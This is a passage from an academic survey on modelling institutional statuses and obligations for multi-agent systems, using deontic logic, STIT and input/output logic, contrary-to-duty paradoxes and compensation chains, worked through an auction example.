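2. Whoever first occupies a piece of land has it as her property.
3. Whoever has land as her property has the right to its exclusive use.

Lines 2 and 3 form a constitutive rule, with "property" as the new status. Deleting the word and joining the two lines gives line 1 again, and people who follow either version behave the same way. On this view, the word saves effort by summarising rules that people would otherwise have to repeat, but the institution could exist without it.

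Searle's reply focuses on where line 1 comes from. The strategies in the game are instructions to "use the land if you came first, otherwise leave it". An instruction to use something is not a right to it, and he accuses Hindriks and Guala of slipping the right in when they summarised the strategies. He also thinks equilibrium is the wrong explanation for duties. He drives on the right only because everybody else does, but his duty to keep a promise does not depend on whether other people keep theirs.

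Searle objects that an account of institutions must explain where obligation comes from. In *Understanding institutions* (2015), Hindriks and Guala answer that such an account should be compatible with different theories of how people override selfish desires, which leaves the origin of obligation to a separate theory. They also deny that people need collective intentions to coordinate.

In *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, Morin doubts that the grammatical form of a rule matters much. Searle's standard example of a regulative rule, "drive on the right", can also be written as "not driving on the right counts as an infraction". Morin argues that a rule gets its force by spreading through a population. If he decides that a key on his keyboard is called Jacqueline, the rule is well formed but has no social effect. Searle could accept much of this, since he too holds that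 a status works only as long as people accept it.

### Rewriting the auction's rules

The rewriting succeeds for the auction's basic duty. Rules 1, 2 and 3 become a single rule: "The agent whose message named the highest amount, among messages sent while the auction was open, must pay 100 by day 3." The new rule doesn't use the words "bid" or "winner", and it produces the same violations as the original three in every run.

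Leaving a status out of a model can require many more rules when the status has several sources and several consequences. Suppose there are three ways to become the winner and four things that follow from being the winner. With the status, the modeller writes seven rules, three for how someone becomes the winner and four for what follows. Without it, the modeller needs a separate rule for each combination of route and consequence, which makes twelve. This is consistent with Hindriks and Guala's view that the purpose of status terms is to save effort.

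A status term is harder to eliminate when the status includes a power. Suppose a winner can pass its position on to another agent. An agent is then the winner if it made the highest bid or if a winner has passed the position to it. Substituting this definition for "winner" never removes the word, because the definition contains it. A rule can avoid the word by describing a chain of messages, of any length, that starts with the highest bidder and ends with the current holder. A sufficiently expressive language can state this, so the example does not refute Hindriks and Guala, but no one would want to maintain the rule. Their own example avoids the problem because their simplified owner has only a right to use the land, while real owners can also sell it.

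Searle's objection also applies here. "Pay 100 by day 3 if you named the highest amount" is a strategy, and an auditor can see that B did not follow it, but this shows only that B departed from a pattern. Counting this as a violation requires the "must" of rule 3, which no list of strategies contains. Searle is right about the step from strategies to line 1, but his objection does not affect the step from line 1 to lines 2 and 3. A modeller whose language already has an obligation operator can therefore use the rewriting in either direction without taking sides.

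The two views would differ over B's conduct if the item's value to B fell after closing. Suppose the item is initially worth 130 to B and the seller delivers only after payment. B gains 30 by paying on time, 20 by paying late and nothing by never paying, so complying is its best option. If the value then falls to 90, never paying becomes the best option. The normative state does not change, and for Searle neither does B's reason to pay. On the equilibrium account, B no longer has an incentive to follow the payment rule.

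### Declared statuses and accepted ones

A model that followed Searle and Ludwig would record who accepts the institution and whether enough of them still do. To follow Hindriks and Guala, it would need the agents' payoffs and their expectations about one another, so that a program could test whether following the rules is in each agent's interest. Most formal models include neither kind of information, because the designer declares the statuses. Fornara and colleagues write that institutional facts exist only through common agreement, but their model doesn't represent that agreement. Viganò's checker takes the initial statuses as input.

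This is often harmless. If one company runs the auction and holds the bidders' deposits, "winner" has consequences because the company's server moves the money. In an open market it can mislead. If most sellers move to a rival house and stop honouring this one's results, the program will still name winners and log violations. Its records will not show that these statuses now have no more effect than Morin's name for his key.

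A modeller can represent acceptance as a further fact, for instance by having each agent register its agreement and applying the rules only while enough agents are registered. Withdrawal should then affect only future auctions, since otherwise B could win, withdraw and owe nothing. However, registration is weak evidence of acceptance, because agents may stay registered long after they stop accepting the rules. The proportion of winners who pay and sellers who deliver would be better evidence.

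Who confers a status matters more when the status is personhood. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, rather than a property to be discovered. They argue that a community can confer some of these without the others, so an AI agent could, for example, be open to sanctions without having a vote.

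Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Nobody is left to hold responsible. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. They contrast this with the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The ship's status mainly makes it answerable to others, while the river's mainly creates duties that people owe to it. A bundle that lists only the holder's own powers and duties would be nearly empty for the river.

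They also require that a person be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. If B were an ownerless agent, rule 3 would still give it a duty to pay, but the seller would need B to have a stable identity and an account to pursue. The comparison with ships is weakest here because a ship is in one harbour at a time, while somebody can copy software and run it elsewhere. Seizing the funds therefore looks more promising than arresting the program.

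People who base personhood on consciousness or rationality will object that a community can be wrong about who is a person. Leibo and colleagues deny that there is any fact for the community to get wrong. On either view, a model has the same practical problem. A developer can enter an ownerless agent as "legally liable" in a registry, and the program will then assign it debts and record its missed payments, even if no court would hear a claim against it.

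## Writing down what an agent must do

The winner's bundle contains the entry "Pay 100 by day 3", which is still written only in English. To check B's conduct, a program needs a version that determines which courses of events comply with the entry. The simplest notations are easy to fill in and compare with a log. Richer ones can also express who has to act and what follows from a duty, but they entail unintended consequences.

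### Roles, acts and objects

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, write a norm as a triple of role, act and object with a qualifier in front. In their model of trading, must((Buyer, Pay, PayForm)) obliges the buyer to pay. Other qualifiers specify circumstances. For example, "before" gives the order of two acts, and "at" gives the place where an act happens. The triples contain roles rather than particular agents, so the same norms can govern people, robots or a mixture.

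A grounding connects the list to a real setting. It gives each agent a role and matches acts with behaviours the agents can perform, and kinds of object with actual things. In one example, a robot, Nao, is the buyer and a person, Sally, is the seller. The grounding matches "pay" with giving, the form of payment with cash, and the goods with a battery. Tomic and colleagues point out that these links are counts-as relations. They accept a grounding only if each role has the right number of agents and every agent can do what its role requires with a suitable object. In a chasing game, they replaced a robot runner with a child by changing one assignment.

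The program then examines a trajectory, which is a record of what each agent was doing at each moment. A "must" norm holds if every agent in the role performs a matching behaviour at least once, regardless of the object involved. In one story, Nao gives Sally cash and she gives him a battery. In another, she gives the cash back. The second story still satisfies every "must" norm, because Sally gave something, and violates only the separate "use" norms for the two roles. Under use((Seller, GiveGoods, Goods)), anything the seller gives has to be goods, and a corresponding norm covers what the buyer receives.

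The seller's "use" norm covers this case but is too broad, since Sally would also break it by giving Nao a receipt. The triple is also too short for the auction, because its last place can hold the recipient or the form of payment, but not both. "Pay 100 to the seller" therefore needs two entries, and nothing makes them apply to the same transfer. The list also cannot express a duty either to pay or to return the item, because the qualifiers apply only to complete triples. These limits matter little for a children's game, where a short list that a planner can use directly is more useful than a general theory of duty.

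### Truth in ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic lets the operator O apply to any statement, including one built with "or", "not" and "if". In the model, each possible world w has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything required at w is true. O p is true at w if p is true in all of these ideal worlds. A violation occurs at w if O p is true and p is false there, so a world with a violation is never one of its own ideal worlds.

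The logic has two characteristic axioms:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
- D: O p → ¬O ¬p

Suppose B must pay, and it must be that if B pays, the transfer carries the auction's number. By K, the transfer must carry the number. D holds because at least one ideal world always exists, and p and ¬p cannot both be true in it. D therefore excludes contradictory obligations, which real agents sometimes have.

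A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a convenience that few logicians have defended on its merits. It implies that there were obligations even before the universe contained any rational agents. Together with K, it also produces a puzzle that Alf Ross published in 1941. Let m be "the letter is in the post" and b "the letter is burnt":

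1. m → (m ∨ b) is a truth of logic.
2. So O(m → (m ∨ b)), by the rule.
3. So O m → O(m ∨ b), by K.

A duty to post the letter therefore entails a duty to post it or burn it. Someone who burns it apparently fulfils the second duty while violating the first.

Defenders of the logic reply that the conclusion is true but misleading, because nobody who knew that John had to post the letter would say only that he had to post it or burn it. Critics reject the principle that whatever follows from a duty is also a duty. One way to drop the principle is to list the required propositions for each world and count a proposition as obligatory only if it is on the list. The list can then include "John posts the letter" without including "John posts the letter or burns it".

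The defenders seem right about violations. The duty to post the letter remains in the model after the letter is burned, and the program will report it as broken. But a program that counts fulfilled duties, or an agent that looks for the easiest duty to fulfil, will go wrong. If B must pay 100, it follows in the model that B must pay 100 or erase the log, and B can fulfil this derived duty by erasing the log without paying. A designer can avoid this by using derived obligations only for planning and scoring agents only on enacted norms.

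A related puzzle is harder to dismiss. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then "Jones helps Smith and somebody has robbed Smith" must be true in every ideal world, so it follows that somebody ought to have robbed Smith. In the auction, a duty to refund an overcharged winner would likewise imply that the seller ought to have overcharged. The usual remedy is to move the robbery or the overcharge into a condition outside O. This remedy relies more on conditional duties, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic mishandles those that arise from breaking another duty. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the name "standard" a misnomer because logicians no longer treat the system as the standard.

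### Duty as the avoidance of violation

Alan Ross Anderson proposed in the 1950s to define obligation in terms of violation. He added a constant V, for "a violation has occurred", to the ordinary logic of necessity, where □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly":

- O p := □(¬p → V)

So p is obligatory if its absence necessarily brings a violation. Anderson also assumed that avoiding violation is possible, written ◇¬V.

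All the theorems of standard deontic logic follow from this. To derive D, suppose that p and ¬p were both obligatory. Then there would be a violation whether p was true or false, so a violation would be unavoidable, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning shows that nothing impossible is obligatory, because it would always be false and a violation would again be unavoidable.

Ross's conclusion also follows, but it looks less troubling in this form. O(m ∨ b) now means that there is a violation if the letter is neither posted nor burnt, which is true because not posting it is already a violation. Burning the letter is still a violation, since it leaves the letter unposted.

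The meaning of V is less clear. At first Anderson took it to mean something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". If V required an actual sanction, a winner whom nobody caught would have had no duty to pay. Reading V as "somebody has broken a norm" gives the right result, but philosophers object that the definition then explains obligation in terms of norms, which is close to circular. A modeller who only wants a program to detect violations need not worry about this, because the program can label violations without an analysis of obligation.

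The word "necessarily" causes more practical trouble. The necessity has to come from the rules of the auction, because nothing in physics or logic makes non-payment a violation. In a possible world without rule 3, B could keep its money and break no norm.

### Violation as something an act counts as

Davide Grossi's version of the reduction makes the institution explicit. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, describes it as a logic in which a duty to do p becomes a constitutive rule: in context c, the absence of p counts as a violation. In the notation for classification within a context, this is:

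- [c](¬p → V)

Rule 3 then becomes "in this auction, not having paid 100 by the end of day 3 counts as a violation". Another auction house can require its bidders to publish their names while this one forbids it, without contradiction, because each rule applies only in its own context. With the necessity operator in Anderson's original, both rules would apply to everybody, so a violation would be unavoidable.

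Regulative norms can now also use the chains that constitutive rules form. In King's example, one rule counts a credit-card transfer as payment, and another counts payment as fulfilling a duty. If their contexts are compatible, the transfer counts as fulfilling the duty. The general norm need not mention credit cards, and the auction house can accept a new method of payment without changing that norm. One mechanism can then process all four rules of the auction, since regulative norms are now a special case of constitutive ones.

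King nevertheless decided against the reduction in his own work on laws that govern other laws. A human rights charter may forbid a legislature to impose a certain duty, which is easy to write as a prohibition on an obligation, F O p. Once the prohibition and the obligation have both been turned into statements about violations, it is harder to express that the charter prohibits the duty itself, whether or not anyone breaches it. This problem matters for an auction house that wants to limit the terms sellers may impose on buyers, but not for one that only applies its own rules.

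In either version, a single V is a poor record because it shows only that some violation has occurred. If B fails to pay and another seller fails to deliver, V is true, just as it would be after either failure alone. V doesn't identify the offender or the norm, and it is the same whether B pays an hour late or never. An agent whose only aim is to avoid V has no reason to behave well after its first offence, because V is already true.

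The obvious fix is to use a separate constant for each agent and norm, such as V(B, rule 3), and store the delay or unpaid sum beside it. Anderson's assumption then needs restating. If one norm requires B to publish its name and another requires B to keep it secret, B can avoid either violation but not both. The designer therefore has to check that agents can avoid all the violations together. A failed check reveals a conflict that would have produced a contradiction with a single V. *A Norm-based Truthmaker Semantics for Modal Logic* (Giordani and Saitta, 2026) ties duties to norms more directly. In its semantics, norms are the truthmakers for statements about what must or may be the case.

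### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

The formula O p contains no agent. If p is "the seller has received 100", then O p describes how things ought to be, while rule 3 is about what the winner ought to do. McNamara and Prakken argue that personal duties, such as a duty to attend a meeting on Tuesday, seem to require representing the person and what she has the power to bring about.

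A common approach is to define what an agent ought to do in terms of what ought to be the case, using an operator such as Eᵢ for "agent i brings it about that". B ought to bring about p if it ought to be the case that B brings about p, written O E_B p. The notation separates duties that English tends to blur. If p is "the candle is lit", O ¬E_B p forbids B to light the candle, while O E_B ¬p requires B to make sure that it stays unlit, which may mean locking it away from everybody else. A seller who must not tamper with the bidding log has a duty of the first form, and the firm that stores the log and must make sure nobody tampers with it has one of the second.

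The philosopher John Horty objected to the definition with a case about gambling. A man with $5 can keep it or gamble it for either $10 or nothing. If worlds where he has more money are better, then he gambles and wins in every best world, so it ought to be the case that he gambles. But without information about the odds, it doesn't follow that he ought to gamble.

Horty's alternative ranks actions instead of worlds. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) takes this approach. Each possible history has a numerical value, and an agent's obligations are the effects of its best actions. Gambling may turn out better or worse than keeping the money, so neither action ranks above the other, and the man has no duty to choose either one.

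The objection is strong against a system that derives duties from payoffs but much weaker against the auction, where an ideal world is one in which everyone follows the rules, regardless of how much money they make. Rule 3 requires B to pay, so B pays in every ideal world, and no lucky outcome can lead the program to derive the wrong duty.

Another way to represent acts is to name them. In a logic that John-Jules Meyer proposed in 1988, [α]V means that performing the action α always leads to a violation, so α is forbidden. If omitting α always leads to a violation, α is obligatory. This suits a program that reads a log, because logs also record actions by name. The logic's weakness is that only the final state determines whether there is a violation. An agent that routes the payment through a forbidden account but gets the money to the right place would pass, unless the final state keeps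 a trace of the route.

### Seeing to it that

Logics of "seeing to it that", or STIT logics, identify an act by its agent and its result rather than by a name. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) describes a moment as a set of worlds that can still become actual. Each agent's choices divide this set into groups, and an agent who makes a choice limits the outcome to one group. The formula [i]p, read as "agent i sees to it that p", is true if p holds in every world of the group that i has chosen. Agents must also be independent, so that any choice by one is compatible with any choice by another.

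Suppose that on day 3 B can transfer 100 to the seller's account or do nothing. The seller can move 100 into the same account from another one that it owns, perhaps to make the sale look complete in its books. Let p be "the account has received 100 for the item". There are four possible outcomes:

| | Seller moves 100 | Seller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| B transfers 100 | p | p |
| B does nothing | p | not p |

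Suppose the seller moves the money and B does nothing. Then p is true, and the seller sees to it, because p holds throughout the left-hand column. B does not see to it, because its choice, the bottom row, also contains an outcome without p. If the program stores rule 3 as O p, it will mark the duty as fulfilled although B has paid nothing, whereas if it stores O [B]p, it will record a violation by B.

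Under the stricter formula, B would also be in breach if a business partner paid on its behalf, though most creditors do not care who pays. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore separate "it ought to be the case for B that p", written here as O_B p, from "B ought to see to it that p", which is O_B [B]p. A debt usually has the weaker form, and a duty to sign something in person has the stronger one. In the traditional version of the logic, the weaker form implies the stronger, so the logic cannot express a debt that anyone may settle. They make this implication optional.

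But O_B p again lets the seller's own transfer settle the debt. This is best fixed in the constitutive rule for payment, because no agency operator can make up for a careless definition. If only money from B, or from someone acting for B, counts as payment, and p is "the seller has received payment", then p is false when the seller moves its own money. The weaker formula then gives the right answer for both the partner and the seller.

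Under the operator [i], B "sees to it" that anything inevitable happens, such as the passing of day 3, because it happens in every world of every group. The usual correction is to also require that p could have been false. The operator also applies only when the agent's choice guarantees the result. If the bank occasionally loses transfers, no choice by B ensures that the money arrives, so B never sees to it that the seller has 100, even when the transfer goes through. For an unreliable bank, the duty should be to send a valid payment order, with a separate rule for lost transfers.

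Violation constants work in this setting too. Payette (2017), in *Normative Inconsistency*, combines a STIT logic with a version of Anderson's reduction. For a duty that B must perform itself, the combined formula could be:

- □(¬[B]p → V(B, rule 3))

Here □ means "whatever happens at this moment". Unlike Anderson's original, the formula records who had to act and which rule is broken.

### Duties that an agent cannot perform

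Anderson's assumption ensures that whatever is obligatory is possible, but not that the agent with the obligation can do it. If B has no money left, it is still possible for the seller to receive 100 from somebody else. Van Berkel and Lyon formalise ten readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can", and several would change what B owes.

On the ability reading, B has a duty only if one of its available choices guarantees the result. This protects agents from impossible demands, but it would also let B escape the debt by spending its money on day 2. The control reading also requires that B can guarantee the opposite result. The table shows that B fails this test even with plenty of money, because the seller may still move 100 into the account if B does nothing. With p as defined in the table, the control reading would mean that B never had the duty. Van Berkel and Lyon describe this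 reading as perhaps too strong, and it is clearly too strong for debts.

A weaker reading, which requires only that whatever B ought to do *ought* to be within B's power, suits the auction better. If B spends the money and becomes insolvent, it still owes 100, and it has also failed to keep itself able to pay. The auction house can test ability once, before the duty arises, much as Tomic and colleagues check that a robot is capable of a role before assigning it. If the house counts a message as a bid only when the sender has deposited enough money to cover it, the duty can stand whatever happens to B's finances afterwards.

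## Duties that arise once a duty has been broken

Rule 4 of the auction applies only to a winner who has already broken rule 3. Contrary-to-duty obligations like this one are common. People who break a promise ought to apologise, and borrowers who return a library book late must pay a fine. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) notes that they also occur in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A model for agents that can break rules has to specify what they must do afterwards. Standard deontic logic defines duties by worlds where nobody breaks any, and it cannot adequately represent even a set of four ordinary sentences about such duties.

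### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm's example from 1963 concerns a man, Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences can all be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let g be "Jones goes" and t "Jones tells them he is coming". The symbols that stay closest to the English wording lead to a contradiction:

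1. O g
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O ¬t
4. ¬g
5. O g → O t, from line 2 by axiom K
6. O t, from lines 1 and 5
7. O ¬t, from lines 3 and 4
8. ¬O ¬t, from line 6 by axiom D
9. Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other.

Giving up axiom D removes line 8 but leaves Jones with both a duty to tell and a duty not to tell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that these duties combine into O(t ∧ ¬t), and since a contradiction implies everything, everything becomes obligatory.

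The other escape is to move the O in one or both of the conditionals. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, sets out all four combinations:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O ¬t | Contradiction |
| g → O t | ¬g → O ¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies |

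The formula g → O t is true whenever g is false, so it is true if Jones stays at home, whatever his duties are. If Jones goes in every ideal world, then "if he does not go, he does not tell" is also true in every ideal world, because its condition never holds there. In the auction, O(B does not pay 100 by day 3 → B pays 110 by day 10) would likewise follow from rule 3 alone, as would the same formula with a million in place of 110.

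Even without sentence 2, lines 1 and 7 combine into O(g ∧ ¬t), which wrongly implies that Jones ought to go and help without telling anyone. Logicians call results like this the pragmatic oddity. Similarly, B would have a duty after day 3 to pay both 100 and 110, a total of 210.

### Two kinds of detachment

Chisholm's contradiction depends on two ways of deriving a duty from a conditional duty. The notation O(q | p) means "if p, then it ought to be that q".

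- Factual detachment: from p and O(q | p), infer O q.
- Deontic detachment: from O p and O(q | p), infer O q.

Line 7 uses factual detachment, since Jones does not go, and line 6 uses deontic detachment, since he ought to go. Without factual detachment, B could default and never acquire an actual duty to pay 110. Deontic detachment helps with planning. If the seller ought to deliver the item, and ought to insure the item if it delivers, then it ought to arrange the insurance before delivering. But a logic that allows both kinds of detachment without restriction gives Jones contradictory duties.

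### Ranking the worlds

In 1969 Bengt Hansson proposed to rank possible worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal ones and the rest. O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. A plain O q means that q holds in the best worlds overall. One ranking that fits Jones is:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and does not tell them.
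4. He stays at home after telling them he is coming.

In the best world, he goes, which gives sentence 1. The best world where he goes is one where he tells, which gives sentence 2. The best world where he stays at home is one where he does not tell, which gives sentence 3. Sentence 4 is a fact about the actual world. The sentences are consistent, and none makes another redundant.

This approach keeps deontic detachment and gives up factual detachment, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming even though he isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what use a conditional duty is if nobody can ever detach it, and describes the usual amendment, which allows factual detachment once the condition is settled. If Jones can no longer go, only the third and fourth worlds are still possible. The third is better, so he ought not to tell them he is coming.

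Won argues that the amended account still misdescribes his predicament. Suppose Jones is a firefighter who has missed the last train. Three things seem true of him:

- He still has the duty to go, and he has violated it.
- He now ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.
- These two facts do not put him in a dilemma.

Ranking all the worlds gives the first and third but not the second. Restricting the ranking to the worlds that remain open gives the second and third, but the duty to go disappears, just as it would if bad weather had stopped the trains and Jones had never been able to help. If the modeller requires both O g and O ¬t, Jones goes without telling in the best worlds, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

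Won solves this by separating two uses of "ought". Some ought-statements express rules, which determine the ranking and still hold after a violation. Others express judgements about the best option still open. "Jones ought to go" is a rule, and "Jones ought not to tell" is a judgement drawn from the rules and the facts.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones had earlier separated ideal from actual obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. The first is that "ought" does not seem ambiguous in this way. The second is that their actual obligations depend on what the agent has decided, so the Jones in the example could end his duty to go by deciding to stay at home. Won avoids the second problem because, on her account, Jones ought to go for as long as he can. The first objection matters to a theory of English but hardly to a program, which can keep one list of broken rules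 and another of things to do now.

Ranking worlds also loses a useful inference. If Smith should not kill Jones, he should not kill Jones in the morning, but Hansson's definition does not guarantee this, because it may not be morning in any of the best worlds overall. Yet if every duty carries over to more specific conditions, Chisholm's contradiction returns. Jones's duty to go and tell yields a duty to tell, which then carries over to the case where he does not go. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) blocks only this sequence. A duty can carry over to conditions under which the agent can still fulfil it, but not after it has been weakened, as from "go and tell" to "tell".

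### Dating the obligations

Another solution attaches a time to each obligation. Suppose the last train leaves at six. O₅ and O₇ denote what ought to be the case as of five and seven o'clock.

- At five, Jones can still go. From O₅ g and O₅(t | g), it follows that O₅ t.
- At seven, it is settled that he does not go. From ¬g and O₇(¬t | ¬g), it follows that O₇ ¬t.

The two conclusions never hold at the same time. This approach allows deontic detachment while the duty can still be fulfilled, and factual detachment only once the condition is settled. A log can record the violation as a duty that held at five and that Jones did not fulfil. The approach also distinguishes the firefighter from the man whose trains never ran, since only the firefighter was able to go at five.

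This treatment suits the auction well. B can still change its mind after announcing on day 1 that it will not pay, so it breaks its duty only if it has not paid by the end of day 3.

The order of events can still cause a problem. Suppose Jones has to telephone his neighbours before the train leaves. He ought to tell them he is coming, so he does, and then he stays at home. By the time sentence 3 yields a duty not to tell them, he has already told them. Van der Torre and Tan observe that temporal versions of the example usually assume that the condition comes before the duty, and that representing Chisholm's original requires additional machinery.

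A harder case, from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, involves no passage of time. A holiday cottage ought to have no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be one. An owner who has a dog there is breaking the first rule and, at the same time, ought to have a sign up. The dated model never yields this second duty, because the owner could remove the dog at any time and so its presence is never settled. Many rules for software have this form, such as "do not store passwords, but if you do, encrypt them". An operator who is told only to delete the passwords, and delays, leaves them readable in the meantime.

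### Cutting back the set of rules

Input/output logic, which Boella and van der Torre use for constitutive rules, was first developed for conditional norms. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from the view that people can follow or break a norm but that it cannot be true or false. This is why they write norms as pairs instead of formulas. With ⊤ for a condition that always holds, Jones's norms are:

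- (⊤, g)
- (g, t)
- (¬g, ¬t)

The input is the fact ¬g. The first and third norms apply, so the output is g and ¬t. If the designer also lets outputs serve as new inputs, a form of deontic detachment, g triggers the second norm and adds t, which makes the output inconsistent.

Makinson and van der Torre address this by finding the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input. The first norm is excluded because its output g conflicts with the fact ¬g. The other two remain, and the output is ¬t. In *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, Steen (2025) works through the same example and presents rio, a program that computes such outputs. It returns a compact list from which all the current obligations follow, so an agent in a new situation does not have to guess which duties to ask about.

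The method keeps factual detachment as long as the resulting duty is consistent with the facts. Deontic detachment is optional and works only from duties that remain after the cut. A drawback is that Jones's duty to go is missing from the output, although Steen notes that it is in principle still in force. Similarly, a monitor for the auction would find B's duty to pay 110 but not B's violation of rule 3. The designer can catch such violations by separately comparing each applicable norm with the facts before cutting any.

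The input must also contain only settled facts. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces this requirement to Hansson's view that what has occurred cannot be undone. Makinson and van der Torre themselves doubt that the cut is right for facts that someone could still change, such as the dog at the cottage.

A more awkward problem is that the result depends on whether requirements are worded as one norm or several. Suppose a single norm requires the cottage to have neither a fence nor a dog. When a dog arrives, the whole norm no longer applies, including the ban on fences. Similarly, if a single norm in the auction required the winner, B, to pay 100 and keep the price confidential, B would be free to publish the price after failing to pay.

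Splitting the norm in two solves this but can create a new problem. Suppose a further norm requires a cottage with a dog to have a fence and a warning sign. The unsplit version clearly requires both, but the split version gives two largest consistent sets, one that forbids a fence and one that requires it. Makinson and van der Torre say that splitting norms automatically "looks suspiciously like hacking". A modeller who writes the rules by hand can do better by giving each duty its own norm and writing the exception into the ban, so that it forbids a fence unless there is a dog.

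Another difficult case is James Forrester's gentle murder, which van der Torre and Tan discuss. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Killing gently implies killing, and in input/output logic anything that follows from a required output is also required. So if Smith does kill Jones, the output includes a duty to kill him. Standard deontic logic has the same problem. Van der Torre and Tan list several remedies, and the easiest to copy is to apply the duty only to the manner of the act. A norm that forbids cruelty in a killing does not imply a duty to kill. Similarly, an auction house should forbid late payments by any route other than the escrow account, rather than write "a late winner must pay late through the escrow account", which would imply a duty to pay late.

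### Paying 110 instead of 100

The auction's last two rules differ from Chisholm's sentences because paying 110 is meant to make up for not having paid 100. Governatori and Rotolo write such a compensation chain as A ⊗ B, meaning "do A; failing that, do B". At first only A is obligatory. If the agent violates A, B becomes obligatory, and doing B compensates for the violation but does not change the fact that it occurred. A chain can have further links, such as exclusion from future auctions for a winner who does not pay the 110 either.

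A chain ranks the possible outcomes. In Won's ranking for a promise, keeping it is best, breaking it and apologising is second, and breaking it without apologising is worst. B's outcomes, from best to worst, are paying 100 by day 3, paying 110 by day 10, and paying neither.

It is tempting to write the chain as O(A ∨ B), a duty to pay either 100 by day 3 or 110 by day 10. This turns it into a free choice:

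| B's conduct | Compensation chain | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 on day 2 | No violation | No violation |
| Pays 110 on day 8 | One violation, repaired | No violation |
| Pays nothing by day 10 | Two violations | One violation |

The mistake is easy to miss in testing because the two readings differ only when a winner pays late. Under both, a winner who pays on time has a clean record and one who never pays has a violation, so a programmer who tests only those two cases will not see the difference. Under the free-choice reading, the seller also has no grounds for complaint on day 4, and an auction house that bars bidders with a history of default would never bar one who always pays late.

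Some sellers want to offer a choice. For example, a conference that charges 100 for early registration and 110 afterwards has no complaint against people who register late. A modeller can tell which reading is right by asking whether anyone has been wronged on day 4. If B cares only about money, the difference may not matter to it, since it pays the same amounts either way.

Not every contrary-to-duty obligation is a compensation. If Jones stays at home and keeps quiet, he avoids making things worse, but he does not make up for his absence. Writing his duties as "go; failing that, do not tell" would represent his silence as compensation. Similarly, the warning sign at the cottage does not make up for the dog.

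### Cases for testing a formalism

Saint-Croix and Thomason argue that Chisholm's paradox has no single solution because it contains several separate problems, and the cases above support this. A modeller therefore needs more than one test. Carmo and Jones require, among other things, that the formal sentences be consistent and independent of one another. A modeller can check independence by deleting each rule in turn and seeing whether the program can still derive it from the others. Another useful test is to replace the 110 in rule 4 with a million. If the new rule already follows from the old ones, the conditional is too weak.

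The remaining tests concern particular situations. None of the three approaches passes all of them without additions, but failing a test matters only if that kind of situation can arise in the application. For example, a model of an auction house whose duties all have deadlines does not need to handle the cottage case.

| Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Jones can still catch the train but will not | He ought to go and to tell; he has no duty to keep quiet |
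| Jones has missed the last train through his own fault | He ought not to tell; the duty to go is on record as violated; he has no duty to go without telling |
| The trains never ran | He ought not to tell; there is no violation |
| The cottage has a dog | There ought to be a sign now, and the ban on dogs is still being violated |
| Smith kills Jones | He ought to do it gently; he has no duty to kill |
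| A car's doors are open when they ought to be closed | A warning light ought to be on, even though the rule names no agent |
| B pays 110 on day 8 | One violation, repaired; B does not owe 210 |
| B defaults on a rule that also requires confidentiality | B must still keep the price confidential |
| The seller withdraws the item on day 2 and releases B | No violation, and no duty to pay 110 |

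## Tracking violations over time

Suppose B has paid nothing by day 2 and still nothing by day 4. The seller's account looks the same on both days, but by day 4 B has broken a rule. A running system therefore has to keep updating the normative state as time passes. According to *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures* (Alvarez-Napagao, 2015), it must also make the agents aware of that state.

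The current facts alone are not enough to determine whether a norm has been violated. As Hübner, Yan and colleagues point out in *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts*, a state of the world may violate a norm only because an earlier state activated that norm. They therefore compute each new normative state from the previous one and the current facts.

Checking agents built on language models requires the same kind of memory. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks their recorded runs against rules like "an agent may delete something only if somebody has already approved the deletion". A checker that looks at each action in isolation cannot determine whether somebody approved the deletion of that file within the last hour.

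### Duties to achieve and duties to maintain

B's duty to pay 100 by day 3 is an achievement duty, which requires something to happen by a deadline. Suppose the auction house also requires the winner to keep the price confidential until day 10. This is a maintenance duty, which requires something to stay true for a period. If a duty to bring about or preserve p runs from time s to time e, the two work as follows:

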